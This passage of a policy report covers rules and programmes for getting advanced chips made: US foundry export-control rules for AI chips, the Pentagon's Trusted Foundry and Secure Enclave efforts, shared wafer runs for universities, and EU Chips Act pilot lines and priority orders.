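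The extension also left the 180-day limit unclear. Under the regulation, the 180 days run from the day a designer applies. A company that applied on 1 July 2026 would reach day 180 on 28 December, so it would lose its status as soon as the new deadline passed. But the bureau's notice can be read as giving applicants 180 days after the deadline. A designer that applies on 31 December has until 29 June 2027 on either reading.

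The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made a bigger change when it took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of the rule concerns overseas data centres and the countries that need licences for AI chips, but it also removes the two counting methods for many designers. According to the Korean technology newspaper ETNews's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), the change affects designers that are located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or have an ultimate parent there. It also affects designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All of these designers can now overcome the presumption only with a statement from an approved or authorized designer.

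| Designer | Can its own datasheet overcome the presumption? | Can a transistor count overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list | Yes | Not needed |
| Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and similar; not on the list | Yes until 31 December 2026; then for up to 180 days after applying | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil; not on the list | No | Until 19 November 2026 |
| China | No, and it cannot apply | Until 19 November 2026 |

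The bureau said it aimed to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced fabs in third countries. According to ETNews, it had in mind a form of evasion in which Chinese investors set up a company in South-East Asia, split an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. The newspaper also reports that mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status used the counting methods, so the change also hurts legitimate small firms in those countries. Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions* reports that one Malaysian designer does not expect to be harmed.

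The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Whether a foundry needs a licence now seems to depend on where the chip is going and where the buyer and its parent are headquartered. The details may change again, because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

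### A 5 nanometre chip from tape-out to shipment

Suppose a start-up in Singapore has designed a 5 nanometre chip that runs small language models in data centres. The die measures 150 square millimetres, and the chip performs 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is 100 × 8 = 800, half the lowest limit, so it is not a restricted AI chip.

The start-up tapes out the design at a Taiwanese foundry in March 2026. The rule applies when the foundry ships the chip, but a sensible foundry checks before production to avoid making wafers it cannot deliver. The start-up is not on the approved list, and Singapore is not among the places whose designers can be authorized. The foundry therefore cannot rely on the start-up's datasheet, even though it is accurate.

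It counts transistors instead. If the process fits about 170 million into a square millimetre, which is roughly right for 5 nanometres, the die has at most

150 × 170 million = 25.5 billion transistors.

That is below 30 billion. The foundry packages the chips in Taiwan, signs the attestation and ships them to Singapore in September without a licence. If the start-up had put two of these dies in one package, the quick method would have given a total of 51 billion. The foundry would then have had to use the design file to show that the true number was below 30 billion, or apply for a licence.

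In December the start-up orders a second batch of the same chip. The foundry can no longer use the count, because the designer is in Singapore. The batch must wait until officials in Washington either approve the start-up as a designer or grant the foundry a licence, even though the chip and its owners have not changed since September.

A Dutch start-up with an identical chip would have an easier time. Until the end of 2026, the foundry could accept the start-up's datasheet after filling in the vetting form, and would report the sale in the next quarterly report. If the start-up applied for approval on 31 December and the committee had not answered by 29 June 2027, the foundry could rely on the transistor count instead. A shipment to the Netherlands may not need a licence anyway, because the worldwide licence requirement is gone.

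### Industry's objections

*SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) set out the objections of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue. The bureau had put the rule into force before inviting comments, as export law allows, so the association had to object afterwards.

Several of the association's complaints concern small designs. It asked the bureau to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, or at least those without high-bandwidth memory, and to exempt shared wafer runs altogether. A shared run typically yields a few hundred dies of each design, which the foundry usually delivers unpackaged, but both of the rule's counting methods assume that the foundry or an approved company does the packaging. A university team that wants forty bare dies to mount in its own laboratory would therefore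 have to rely on authorized status, and from 2027 it would have to apply to the same committee as a company making millions of chips.

The bureau partly answered this in its published reasoning. A foundry that ships bare dies cannot know how many of them will end up in one package, and the rule was meant to close that gap. The argument is weak for shared runs because they involve so few dies. As a fallback, the association proposed an exception for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per run for each end user. On paper, 600 of the Singapore start-up's chips would together match the performance of about thirty H100s. A shell company could place such an order many times under different names, so the exception would still need some vetting, but much less than a full application.

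Another complaint was that, when the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the packaging company has to certify a finished product before it has received the wafers, because the foundry needs its attestation before shipping them. The association also asked whether the transistor count includes dummy transistors, which only help the fab make an even surface. The rule tells companies that count from the design file to include "both active and passive" transistors, which does not clearly answer the question. Another request was for automatic approval of approved companies' subsidiaries.

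On the overall burden, the bureau argued that designers in allied countries and Taiwan bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue and could proceed without a licence. It also placed the reporting duty on a handful of foundries instead of hundreds of designers. It estimated that the rule would add 375 licence applications a year, and that 1,704 other submissions would take 385 hours in all, or less than 14 minutes each. It expected the extension to bring 75 requests, which it estimated would take 38 hours in all, or about half an hour each. That looks far too low for an application that covers ownership, chip specifications and record-keeping, especially for a start-up without an export lawyer.

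The extension was a real concession, but it changed only the dates and granted none of the association's requests. The bureau has since made the rule much stricter for designers in Singapore and the other affected countries.

### What the approval covers

Under the rule, the committee vets chip designers in advance. If a designer has not been approved, the foundry or packaging company checks the size of the chip. This is a reasonable way to catch a customer like Sophgo, which could no longer get a large AI chip made just by describing it as something else.

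The application covers intended uses, and the committee considers the applicant's ability to prevent misuse, but nobody checks the safety of the AI models that the chip will train or run. A foundry could hardly do so, because the same chip can run thousands of programs, many of which nobody has written yet. A government that wanted to check how people use AI chips would have to do it at the data centre.

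Transistor counts are also an imperfect guide to performance. If the Singapore start-up's chip performed 250 trillion operations per second instead of 100, its total processing performance would be 2,000 and its performance density about 13. That would make it a restricted AI chip, though it could still have only 25.5 billion transistors. The bureau considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of general-purpose processors, but a chip designed only for AI can get much more speed from the same number of transistors.

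The application procedure has gaps for newcomers. The bureau publishes the factors the committee considers, but the list is open-ended. The section on applications sets no deadline for a decision and does not require the committee to explain a refusal. The agencies on the committee selected the first 33 designers partly for their long history of buying advanced chips. The bureau says the committee will judge later applicants by the same factors, but a start-up with its first design has no such history.

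## Secure chipmaking for the US Department of Defense

When the US Department of Defense orders a chip, officials vet the plant that makes it, rather than the customer as under the foundry rule, to guard against anyone there copying a military design or secretly adding a circuit to it. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has done this since 2004 through its Trusted Foundry programme. The programme's plants fell far behind the leading edge, and the department is now paying for secure production in a commercial Intel plant.

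### What a trusted plant must do

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency with about 200 staff in California, accredits the plants. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists four things a trusted source must do:

- keep an assured chain of custody, so that the government knows who has handled the chip at every stage
- prevent anyone from altering the chip, deliberately or by accident
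- protect it from reverse engineering and from attempts to find its functions or weaknesses
- face no reasonable threat of an interruption in supply

DMEA accredits design houses, mask makers, brokers, packaging companies and test laboratories as well as fabs. If it accredited only fabs, someone at an unaccredited mask maker could copy or change a design before it reached the trusted fab.

It also assesses the people who do the work. If a design is classified, general US security rules require government clearances for the plant and for every employee who sees the design. Unclassified military designs usually fall under arms-export rules, which treat showing technical data to a foreign employee as an export unless that person is a permanent resident. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), which the department sponsored,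 cites an estimate that 40% of highly skilled chip workers in the United States were born abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents, so the rules exclude a smaller share, but the plant has to check everyone.

A trusted plant may also work for commercial customers. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry company, makes commercial chips at its fab in Malta, New York. DMEA accredited the fab in 2023 for work that includes its 12 nanometre process, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023).

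### Who uses the programme and who pays

A Pentagon instruction requires programmes to use accredited suppliers for chips designed or adapted for a specific military purpose. Since February 2024, programmes have needed approval from the head of their part of the department to use any other supplier, according to *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025).

The requirement doesn't cover off-the-shelf chips, which make up most of what the military uses. According to the National Academies, only 2% of the department's chips come from trusted suppliers. Because of the exemption, a programme that can't get a custom chip made in time often buys a commercial one instead, and that chip often comes from a plant abroad that DMEA has never examined.

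An office within DMEA negotiates contracts with foundries for the whole US government. Government users can order prototypes, small or large production batches, or a place on a shared wafer run, and can reuse standard circuit blocks from a library. The university team with its forty chips could probably use these services only as part of a government project.

The largest contract is a ten-year agreement with GlobalFoundries from 2023, worth up to $3.1 billion. The government sometimes pays for buildings and equipment too. Defense and Munitions reports a five-year contract worth up to $190 million to equip a packaging plant in Florida run by the chipmaker SkyWater. Blessing explains that accreditation lets a supplier bid for government work but doesn't guarantee any.

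### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

In the 1990s the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had its own chip plant, run by National Semiconductor. In 2004 the Department of Defense and the agency set up the Trusted Foundry programme, and IBM won a ten-year contract as the only provider of secure foundry services. IBM's advanced fabs in the United States had plenty of other work, so military orders didn't have to cover the cost of keeping them up to date.

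This arrangement ended after IBM decided in 2014 to stop making chips. In 2015 it transferred its fabs to GlobalFoundries, whose main investor was an arm of the government of the United Arab Emirates, so the sale needed approval from the US committee that reviews foreign investments. The department moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary, with an option to renew it each year until 2023.

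*U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that the programme's one advanced fab could make nothing finer than 32 nanometres by 2017, when TSMC was already making 10 nanometre chips. The National Academies put the limit at a coarser 90 nanometres around 2018. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, whose private owners decide which processes are worth the money, stopped developing anything finer than 12 nanometres. In 2019 it agreed to sell IBM's old fab at East Fishkill, New York, to the company now called onsemi. DMEA has accredited that fab again (I-Connect007, *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense*, 2024), but it now makes power chips.

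GlobalFoundries' 12 nanometre process was about five years old when DMEA accredited it, and it will be about fifteen when the current contract ends in 2033. Even so, ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* describes a GlobalFoundries fab as the most advanced trusted foundry making chips at scale for the US military.

### The cost of having few customers

The military buys too few chips to keep a modern fab busy. In *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2017), published by the defence trade association NDIA, an industry working group put the department's share of the chip market below 1%. The group suggested pooling orders with other agencies and with industries that have similar security needs. The National Academies are sceptical because past attempts to pool demand mostly failed. They add that even raising an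 order from 10,000 chips to 100,000 falls short of what modern chip development requires.

Trusted suppliers also face low order volumes. The programme has about 80 accredited facilities, but only 16 are fab lines, and many of those are the only source of what they make. Their owners spend heavily to meet the department's requirements and often can't earn enough from its orders to justify staying in the programme.

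DMEA's own small fab is an extreme case. The department's inspector general found that between January 2014 and July 2019, DMEA spent $32.4 million maintaining the fab and used it to supply five lots of wafers. That is about $6.5 million a lot, or $260,000 a wafer if each lot had the usual 25. The National Academies point out that $30 million may still be a modest price if it keeps an important old weapon working.

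The same arithmetic is much worse at the leading edge. Take the estimate of $28 billion for a 2 nanometre fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month. The National Academies say that a fab stays state of the art for three to five years. Over five years, a full fab would make 3 million wafers, so the construction cost per wafer would be

$28 billion ÷ 3 million ≈ $9,300.

If the military were the only customer and used 1% of the capacity, the figure would be about $930,000. At 600 chips per wafer, construction would add about $16 to the cost of each chip in the first case and $1,560 in the second, excluding running costs. A smaller fab would cost less in total, but it would still need at least one of each expensive machine.

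The department could easily afford an extra $1,560 per chip in a missile or a fighter aircraft. The total cost is the main difficulty, because building such a fab every five years would cost $5.6 billion a year, about eighteen times the yearly maximum under the GlobalFoundries contract.

### What the National Academies recommended

The National Academies concluded that it would be "self-defeating" for the department to build a separate chip infrastructure. They wrote that as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing, no chip can both meet the department's traditional security rules and be made on the most advanced process. They also found that the department's rules created significant barriers to using the new American fabs that the government was helping to pay for.

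The study also identified delay as a problem. The Air Force needed a custom chip for a billion-dollar project to make satellite navigation resistant to jamming. Engineers designed the chip quickly, but the project then spent years completing the administrative steps needed to justify using a GlobalFoundries or Intel plant. The study recommended quick decisions about where a programme may have its chips made, and a system for judging a chip's security from evidence about how the plant made it. Once that system exists, programme managers should be able to buy chips without further review, which is a form of pre-approval.

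To reduce the cost, the study proposes tying government money for fabs to guaranteed access. In one version, the department would pay a percentage of the cost of a new process and a commercial fab, and receive priority for up to the same percentage of the fab's output. It would pay normal prices for the wafers, and the owner could sell whatever the military didn't use. In an emergency, the fab would have to take military orders first, up to the agreed share. For the $28 billion fab in the example, a 1% share would cost $280 million and reserve 500 wafers a month. The department would get as many wafers as from its own fab for a hundredth of the construction cost, though it would also owe a share of the cost of developing the process.

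The National Academies thought the department would struggle to produce competitive designs on the newest processes even if manufacturing were free. Designing a modern chip is so complex and expensive that even the largest companies find it hard, and the department adds bureaucratic steps of its own. They recommended building design skills inside the department and using AI to make design cheaper.

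### Securing a chip inside a commercial plant

The department had been looking for ways to use ordinary foundries safely for years before the study. In 2017 it hoped to have several leading-edge fabs available by 2019. Engineers have developed several techniques for this:

- In split manufacturing, one fab makes the transistors and a second, trusted one adds some of the wiring, so the first never sees the whole circuit.
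- In logic locking, the designer adds circuits that stop the chip from working properly until its owner loads a secret key after manufacture.
- Inspectors can also photograph samples of the finished chip in fine detail and compare them with the design.

The Pentagon's main policy since then, called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, has been to rely on evidence. Commercial fabs already measure their wafers closely to find defects, and independent checkers could use those data to look for signs of tampering. In May 2020 a senior Pentagon research official said the trusted-foundry method of buying custom chips had failed. The replacement ran late. A law required new security standards by January 2021, but the National Academies found the department three years behind. In 2025 the department issued an instruction requiring evidence-based assurance in decisions about chips, mainly to give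 programmes another option when no trusted supplier is available, according to Blessing.

NIST's *Vision for Success* (2023), which set goals for the subsidies in the CHIPS Act of 2022, called for secure leading-edge production for the military "in a commercial production environment". In September 2024 Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion under the act to fund such production through a programme called Secure Enclave. Albon (2024) reported in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* that the Pentagon would oversee the programme.

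In August 2025 the Trump administration used the Secure Enclave award, by then $3.2 billion, to help fund an $8.9 billion purchase of Intel shares. The other $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received. The government got 9.9% of the company but no board seat and no right to inside information, and Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations. Intel received $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which matches the CHIPS Act grants, so it had probably not yet received the Secure Enclave money.

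Military customers have so far made prototypes. In July 2026 Intel (2026) announced the end of RAMP-C, a five-year programme that gave companies access to 18A, Intel's most advanced process in production. Boeing and Northrop Grumman took part as defence suppliers, alongside commercial companies such as Nvidia. James (2026) reports that the programme paid Nvidia and others to run test chips. Intel says these customers can now use Secure Enclave for volume production.

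The arrangement avoids the problem of a nearly empty fab because Intel also uses 18A for its own processors, which appear in more than 200 computer designs. But it makes the military dependent on Intel's commercial success, much as it once depended on IBM's. In its annual report for 2025, Intel was still "seeking to establish" 18A as a foundry process for outside customers. Under the share deal, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. That might discourage another sale like IBM's, but it would not make Intel develop the next process.

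### Designs that should stay off commercial lines

Some defenders of trusted plants hold that the most sensitive designs should never pass through an ordinary commercial line. The best reason is secrecy, because inspectors can test a finished chip for tampering but cannot tell from it whether somebody copied the design files. Once an adversary has the files, improving security at the plant cannot make them secret again. Split manufacturing and logic locking hide part of a design, but researchers have found ways to defeat some versions of both.

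Victoria Coleman, then the Air Force's chief scientist, led a review by 27 experts in 2023. She said afterwards, in Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023), that the Trusted Foundry programme gives the department more confidence that classified information stays protected during manufacture. Her panel also called access to commercial plants essential and, MeriTalk reports, concluded that the department needs both methods.

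Another argument for trusted suppliers is that weapons stay in service for decades, while a commercial foundry may close a production line as soon as it stops being profitable. The military needs old processes to make chips that have to match old equipment, such as a thirty-year-old radar. The benefits of trusted suppliers listed in slides from a 2022 NDIA conference include supply long after normal commercial products end.

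These arguments are convincing for a limited set of chips. A device that stores encryption keys may hold very sensitive secrets and work well at 12 nanometres or above. A processor that runs AI on a drone gains much more from a newer process, because it has to do a lot of computing on little power. For chips that need both secrecy and the newest process, the department has to accept either more risk or worse performance.

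Dividing the work this way would also make the trusted plants harder to sustain, since every design that moves to Intel could take an order away from suppliers that already have too few. In *15 U.S.C. § 4653*, Congress has told the department to plan how to keep trusted production of chips with little commercial demand. If orders can't cover the cost of those plants, the government will have to pay to keep them ready, as it does with DMEA's own fab.

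## Shared wafer runs and Europe's public pilot lines

Universities and start-ups with small budgets usually get chips made by sharing a wafer with other customers. The practice grew out of a course that the engineer Lynn Conway taught at MIT in 1978. An American service called MOSIS later made free chips for university classes but stopped doing so in 2020, according to Guthaus, Batten and colleagues (2023), in *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report*. Most customers of shared runs now pay, often at a subsidised price. The European Union also funds public pilot lines, where outsiders can try experimental processes, and places special duties on some subsidised fabs.

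### Splitting the cost of the masks

A fab's lithography machine prints a wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle can measure at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. In an ordinary order, copies of a single design fill the rectangle, whereas in a shared run the organiser fills it with designs from many customers, who need only one set of masks between them. After production, the organiser has the wafer cut up and sends each customer its own dies. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 rectangles, minus some lost at the edge, so it yields more than forty copies of every design.

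Foundries rarely publish the cost of a full mask set, but a typical industry estimate for a 28 nanometre process is €1.5 million. A customer who wants forty chips would have to pay that before buying any wafers. The customer could instead buy a few square millimetres of a shared wafer through a service such as Europractice, which the EU helps to fund. The table uses Europractice's listed discount prices for GlobalFoundries processes, before any minimum charge.

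| Process | Price per mm² | Chip of 4 mm² | Chip of 25 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | €1,600 | €6,400 | €40,000 |
| 28 nm | €11,300 | €45,200 | €282,500 |
| 22 nm | €17,250 | €69,000 | €431,250 |

At 28 nanometres, the smaller chip costs about 3% of the assumed price of a mask set. The larger one would use up most of the university team's $400,000 grant. Above about 130 square millimetres, a customer would do better to buy its own masks, since

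€1.5 million ÷ €11,300 ≈ 133 mm².

Shared wafer runs therefore help designers who can keep their chips small. A team designing a large AI processor would have to test one part, such as a computing core, and argue from the results that the full chip would work.

The discount is only about 9%, so nearly all of the saving comes from sharing the masks. In 2025 it was available only to academic and research institutions that paid an annual membership fee and were in the EU or one of 17 other countries, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, according to Europractice's *Prototyping & Fabrication Services*. Start-ups pay the standard price. On the GlobalFoundries runs, customers who cancel late or fail to deliver a design that passes the foundry's checks must pay a cancellation fee.

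Shared runs are available on advanced processes. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) includes a 7 nanometre run in April 2026. Customers had to reserve a place by 23 December 2025, sign the order by 6 February and deliver the final design by 5 April. They could expect their chips around 6 August, about seven and a half months after the reservation deadline. Anyone who missed the April run had to wait for the second half of the year, whereas TSMC's 16 nanometre runs take place about every two months.

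TSMC's 7 nanometre process, which entered volume production in 2018, is three generations behind the company's 2 nanometre process. It is still good enough for serious work on AI hardware. Nvidia used it for the A100, its main AI chip of 2020.

### Free places by lottery

For several years, designers could also get chips made for free. Google paid for shared runs on a 130 nanometre process owned by the American foundry SkyWater, and the company Efabless organised them. Anyone could enter, including hobbyists, provided the whole design was open source and others could reproduce it with open-source software. Each run had 40 places, and Efabless chose the projects by lottery. The first run attracted 40 submissions, 60% of them from people who had never designed a chip of this kind, according to Mains in *New MPW-TWO Program Will Provide Fabrication for Fully Open Source Projects*.

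A lottery costs almost nothing to administer and gives a beginner the same chance as a famous laboratory. It works well when places are cheap and the main aim is to let people learn. But entrants can't count on getting a place. If 80 projects compete for 40 places each time, a project has a one in eight chance of losing three draws in a row, which could be disastrous for a doctoral student whose thesis depends on measuring a working chip.

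A lottery also selects applications without regard to quality. That matters little when a place costs a few thousand euros, but a 7 nanometre place is expensive enough to justify expert review.

Efabless also sold guaranteed places with no open-source condition through its chipIgnite service. The company closed suddenly in early 2025, less than a month after its executive Michael Wishart promised "a bright future". *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* reports that 50 academic institutions had been using Efabless and that sources blamed the closure on a grant that never arrived.

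Efabless's shutdown left its customers with unfinished chips. Tiny Tapeout, a project that packs hundreds of tiny designs into one chip, had one batch waiting for packaging and another still in the fab, according to its *Efabless shuts down*. It arranged for IHP, a German research institute, to remake most of the designs. But Tiny Tapeout (2025) told customers that it could ship those chips only to the EU and Switzerland, and only on loan. It also submitted the designs to a run organised by the software company Cadence, which supplied 40 bare dies for each place on the run, too few for everybody.

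Several paid services have since filled the gap:

- ChipFoundry, started by two people from Efabless, again offers runs on SkyWater's process, and bought Efabless's patents and technology in September 2025, as ChipFoundry (2025) announced. A run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half the places. Otherwise they have to wait for the next one.
- Wafer.space, founded by the former Google employee who started the free runs, charges $7,000 for 1,000 chips, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*.
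- IHP offered an open-source run at €1,500 per square millimetre, falling to €1,000 if customers booked enough area. The basic price included 20 bare dies.

ChipFoundry's rule protects it from paying for a half-empty run, but customers bear the risk of delay. Demand looks healthy so far. In November 2025, 316 designs went to ChipFoundry in one tape-out and filled 98% of the space, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025).

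These services are cheap because they use processes that were leading-edge around 2000. They are excellent for teaching and for making sensors and simple processors. The university team could easily afford $7,000, but a chip made this way would be far too slow and use far too much power to test the team's idea about running language models on less electricity.

### What keeps universities off newer processes

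The report by Guthaus and colleagues, based on two workshops funded by the US National Science Foundation in 2021 and 2022, is the best account of the problems university chip designers faced at the time. Price was the main problem with the newest processes. At about 16 nanometres and below, some services required a chip of at least 2 by 2 millimetres, and a chip that size cost close to $100,000. Organisers overbooked some runs and cancelled others. Older processes were popular with academics, but sometimes too few customers wanted them to justify a run.

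A team that had paid for a place on a shared run also needed the process design kit. Many foundries released the kit only to teams that had committed to a tape-out, but a team could hardly commit before seeing whether its design would work on the process. The kits for processes of 28 nanometres and below took up more than a terabyte, and specialists could need days to install one.

Universities often refused to sign foundries' confidentiality agreements because of the clauses on liability, export control and ownership of inventions. Some foundries also imposed a year-long cooling-off period on anyone who wanted to switch to a competitor's similar process. A company might accept that delay as a normal part of business, but a year is a large share of a doctoral student's time.

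Guthaus and colleagues report that export rules forced some classes to run two versions of the design work. Some students used a commercial kit, while others used an open kit for an imaginary process, so their designs could not be manufactured. Which kit a student used depended on national origin, visa status or even whether the student was outside the United States at the time. The two foreign students in the university team of six could face the same problem, and the team could not easily keep its design files from them.

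Some of this has improved. Europractice's most advanced process is now 7 nanometres, down from 12 when the report came out. SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and IHP all have open design kits for older, manufacturable processes, so a class using them needs no confidentiality agreement or separate version for foreign students. One of the EU's pilot lines also now lets researchers explore 2 nanometre designs without committing to manufacture anything.

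Export controls have become stricter, however. The US foundry rule covers TSMC's 7 and 16 nanometre shared runs, so a university that gets a place on one may still have to prove that its chip is not a restricted AI processor.

The report's main proposal was a national chip design centre that would provide training, software and manufacturing. Class projects on old processes would need only a simple application. More expensive research chips would go through merit review, and separate funding tiers would stop a few large projects from using all the money. The United States still has nothing so comprehensive, though smaller programmes use parts of the idea. One of them, CXR, planned a shared run at TSMC on a 28 nanometre process for November 2026 and awarded places by competition, according to NW AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR MPW Shuttle*.

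### Europe's pilot lines

The European Union adopted its Chips Act in September 2023, with up to €3.3 billion of EU money for research, design and pilot lines. There are now five pilot lines, which are small production lines where engineers develop and test a process before anyone builds a full factory for it. NanoIC, at the Belgian research institute imec, works on processes of 2 nanometres and beyond. FAMES, led by the French laboratory CEA-Leti, works on a low-power type of transistor. APECS develops advanced packaging, WBG makes power chips from materials other than ordinary silicon, and PIXEurope makes chips that process light.

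The Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, national governments and industry, oversees the pilot lines. For the first four, Chips JU's *Appendix 2* (2023) set aside up to €1.67 billion of EU money, including €700 million for the most advanced, and national governments committed another €1.76 billion. The partnership owns half the equipment bought for each line, which gives it a say in how the hosts use that equipment.

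In return, the hosts must offer much better access terms than TSMC's customers get. They must open the line to a wide range of public and private users across the EU, transparently and without discrimination. This duty is proportional to the EU's share of the cost, which seems to mean that if the EU pays half, about half of the line's activity must be open on these terms. Large companies pay the market price, or the cost plus a reasonable margin. Universities, start-ups and small firms get lower prices or preferential access.

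The terms leave a lot for each line to decide. At WBG, for example, a user emails a short description of what it wants, and the line promises to make contact within five working days. Panels then judge the proposal's quality, its fit with the line's technology, and how much time it needs given how busy the line is. WBG Pilot Line's *Access mode* contains no price list, because each partner calculates its costs differently and quotes for each request.

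Eligibility depends mainly on where an organisation is based and who controls it. Organisations in the EU and associated countries have priority. A company based there but controlled from elsewhere must show that its project benefits the EU and doesn't threaten economic security. An organisation based elsewhere can gain access through a joint research project or an international agreement. Because these rules apply to institutions, they should restrict foreign students at European universities less than rules based on each person's nationality would. Users may still have to sign confidentiality agreements before any detailed discussion.

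WBG also limits commercial work to 20% of its partners' yearly capacity, because all of them are research organisations. The limit keeps companies that can pay more from crowding out researchers, but it means that a start-up whose prototype succeeds can't stay on the pilot line to make its product.

FAMES accepts requests at any time and also holds an open call from March to May each year. In 2025, the year of its first call, it received 22 requests, including some from the United States and Turkey (Bonnetier, 2026, *Accessing the FAMES Pilot Line*). That is few for a line with up to €420 million in EU funding, although much of that funding pays for equipment and process development. At this level of demand, FAMES probably has more trouble finding applicants than choosing among them.

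NanoIC comes closest to the leading edge, but users cannot yet have their own processors made on its newest processes. It offers design kits for 2 nanometres and for A14, a 1.4 nanometre process. SEMI's *NanoIC Pilot Line* explains that researchers, start-ups and companies in Europe can get the kits by signing a licence agreement. Europractice describes them as tools for creating virtual designs. Designers can place circuits, simulate them and estimate their speed and power use, which is useful for training and for deciding whether an idea deserves more money. Silicon Semiconductor's *NanoIC extends its PDK portfolio* reports that NanoIC hopes to offer tape-outs eventually for a separate memory technology.

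If the university team were based in Europe, it could simulate how its chip might perform at 2 nanometres, then build a working version at 7 or 16 nanometres through a shared run. The simulated results would depend on imec's model of the process, and the chip would need substantial redesign before TSMC could make it at 2 nanometres.

### Open foundries and priority orders

The Chips Act also creates a status, "open EU foundry", for commercial fabs that make chips for other companies. To qualify, a fab must be the first of its kind in the EU, for example because it brings in a process that nobody there has built or promised to build. Its owner must keep investing in new technology and help train workers. If the fab makes chips for outsiders, it must also keep design and manufacturing separate, so that customers' secrets don't reach in-house designers who might compete with them.

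In exchange, the foundry gets preferential access to the pilot lines and faster permits, and national governments may subsidise it if EU competition law allows. Companies that make their own chips can get a similar status for an "integrated production facility".

Calling a foundry "open" means less than calling a pilot line open. The European Commission considers how much capacity the foundry will offer to unrelated companies if there is enough demand, but the Act's section on open foundries sets no minimum share for newcomers, no price limit and no deadline for answering a customer. The fab's owner is much better protected, because the Commission must decide on its application within six months, and must give reasons and allow an appeal if it withdraws the status. A start-up that the foundry turns away has no comparable protection and is in much the same position as one refused by TSMC.

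The foundry's most specific duty to supply applies only in a crisis. National governments, through the Council of the EU, can declare a crisis stage if a serious shortage of chips prevents the supply or repair of essential products in critical sectors such as health, energy and transport. The Commission must first propose the declaration, and a qualified majority of governments must agree. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.

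The Commission may then order an open foundry or an integrated facility to put certain products first. It can also give this order to other chip companies that agreed to accept such orders when they took public money. The order overrides the company's existing contracts, and the company is not liable to customers whose chips arrive late as a result. Only companies in critical sectors and their suppliers can benefit, and they must have tried to deal with the shortage themselves.

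Under the Act, the Commission can issue a priority order only as a last resort, and the buyer must pay a fair and reasonable price. The Commission must first hear the company's objections, and can't issue the order if the fab is unable to make the product or would suffer unreasonable hardship.

A company that refuses to comply can be fined up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a foundry with a turnover of €1 billion a year, the maximum is about €41,000 per working day, or roughly €10 million a year. The foundry might find it cheaper to pay the fine if other customers offered enough extra money for the same wafers.

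Priority orders also can't apply to production outside Europe. TSMC's joint-venture fab in Dresden is designed for processes from 28 to 12 nanometres. It could help a carmaker or medical device manufacturer in a shortage, but it couldn't make a leading-edge AI processor even if the Commission ordered one.

### A new European law and a cancelled American centre

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Act with a Chips Act 2.0. The EU institutions aim to adopt it by the second quarter of 2027, according to a briefing by Astrid (2026), an Italian policy foundation. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the pilot lines and puts more emphasis on turning their results into commercial production. It also clarifies which projects can qualify as first of a kind, including those for specialty materials, manufacturing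 equipment, printed circuit boards and advanced packaging.

The most ambitious part is a plan to build the EU's first plant that combines leading-edge manufacturing with advanced packaging. The Commission says the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres. It thinks pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. Governments will probably have to pay for much of the plant, so they could require it to reserve places for small customers. They would need to settle this before they commit the money, while they still have leverage.

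The United States had also planned shared facilities. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, which a non-profit called Natcast was to run. The plans included a centre for extreme ultraviolet lithography in Albany, New York, a design centre in Sunnyvale, California, and a plant for prototypes and packaging in Tempe, Arizona. The Arizona plant would have been the closest American equivalent to the EU's pilot lines.

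On 25 August 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he was shutting Natcast down. The government had promised it about $7.4 billion and spent more than two years setting it up, but gave it only two weeks' notice, according to Daniel Goetzel, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School. The Albany centre belongs to an established research complex that has other support. The future of the planned design centre and prototype plant is unclear, so a designer can't plan a chip that depends on either.

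Europe's lines look harder to cancel at short notice, because several governments share the cost and the Chips Joint Undertaking owns half the equipment. But their funding is still temporary. The FAMES project runs until 2028, and Europractice has EU support until September of that year, according to Tyndall National Institute's *Europractice 2.0 secures EU funding until September 2028*. A chip can easily take two years to go from first sketch to laboratory tests, so designers starting now already have reason to ask what will happen after 2028.

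### Which device helps whom

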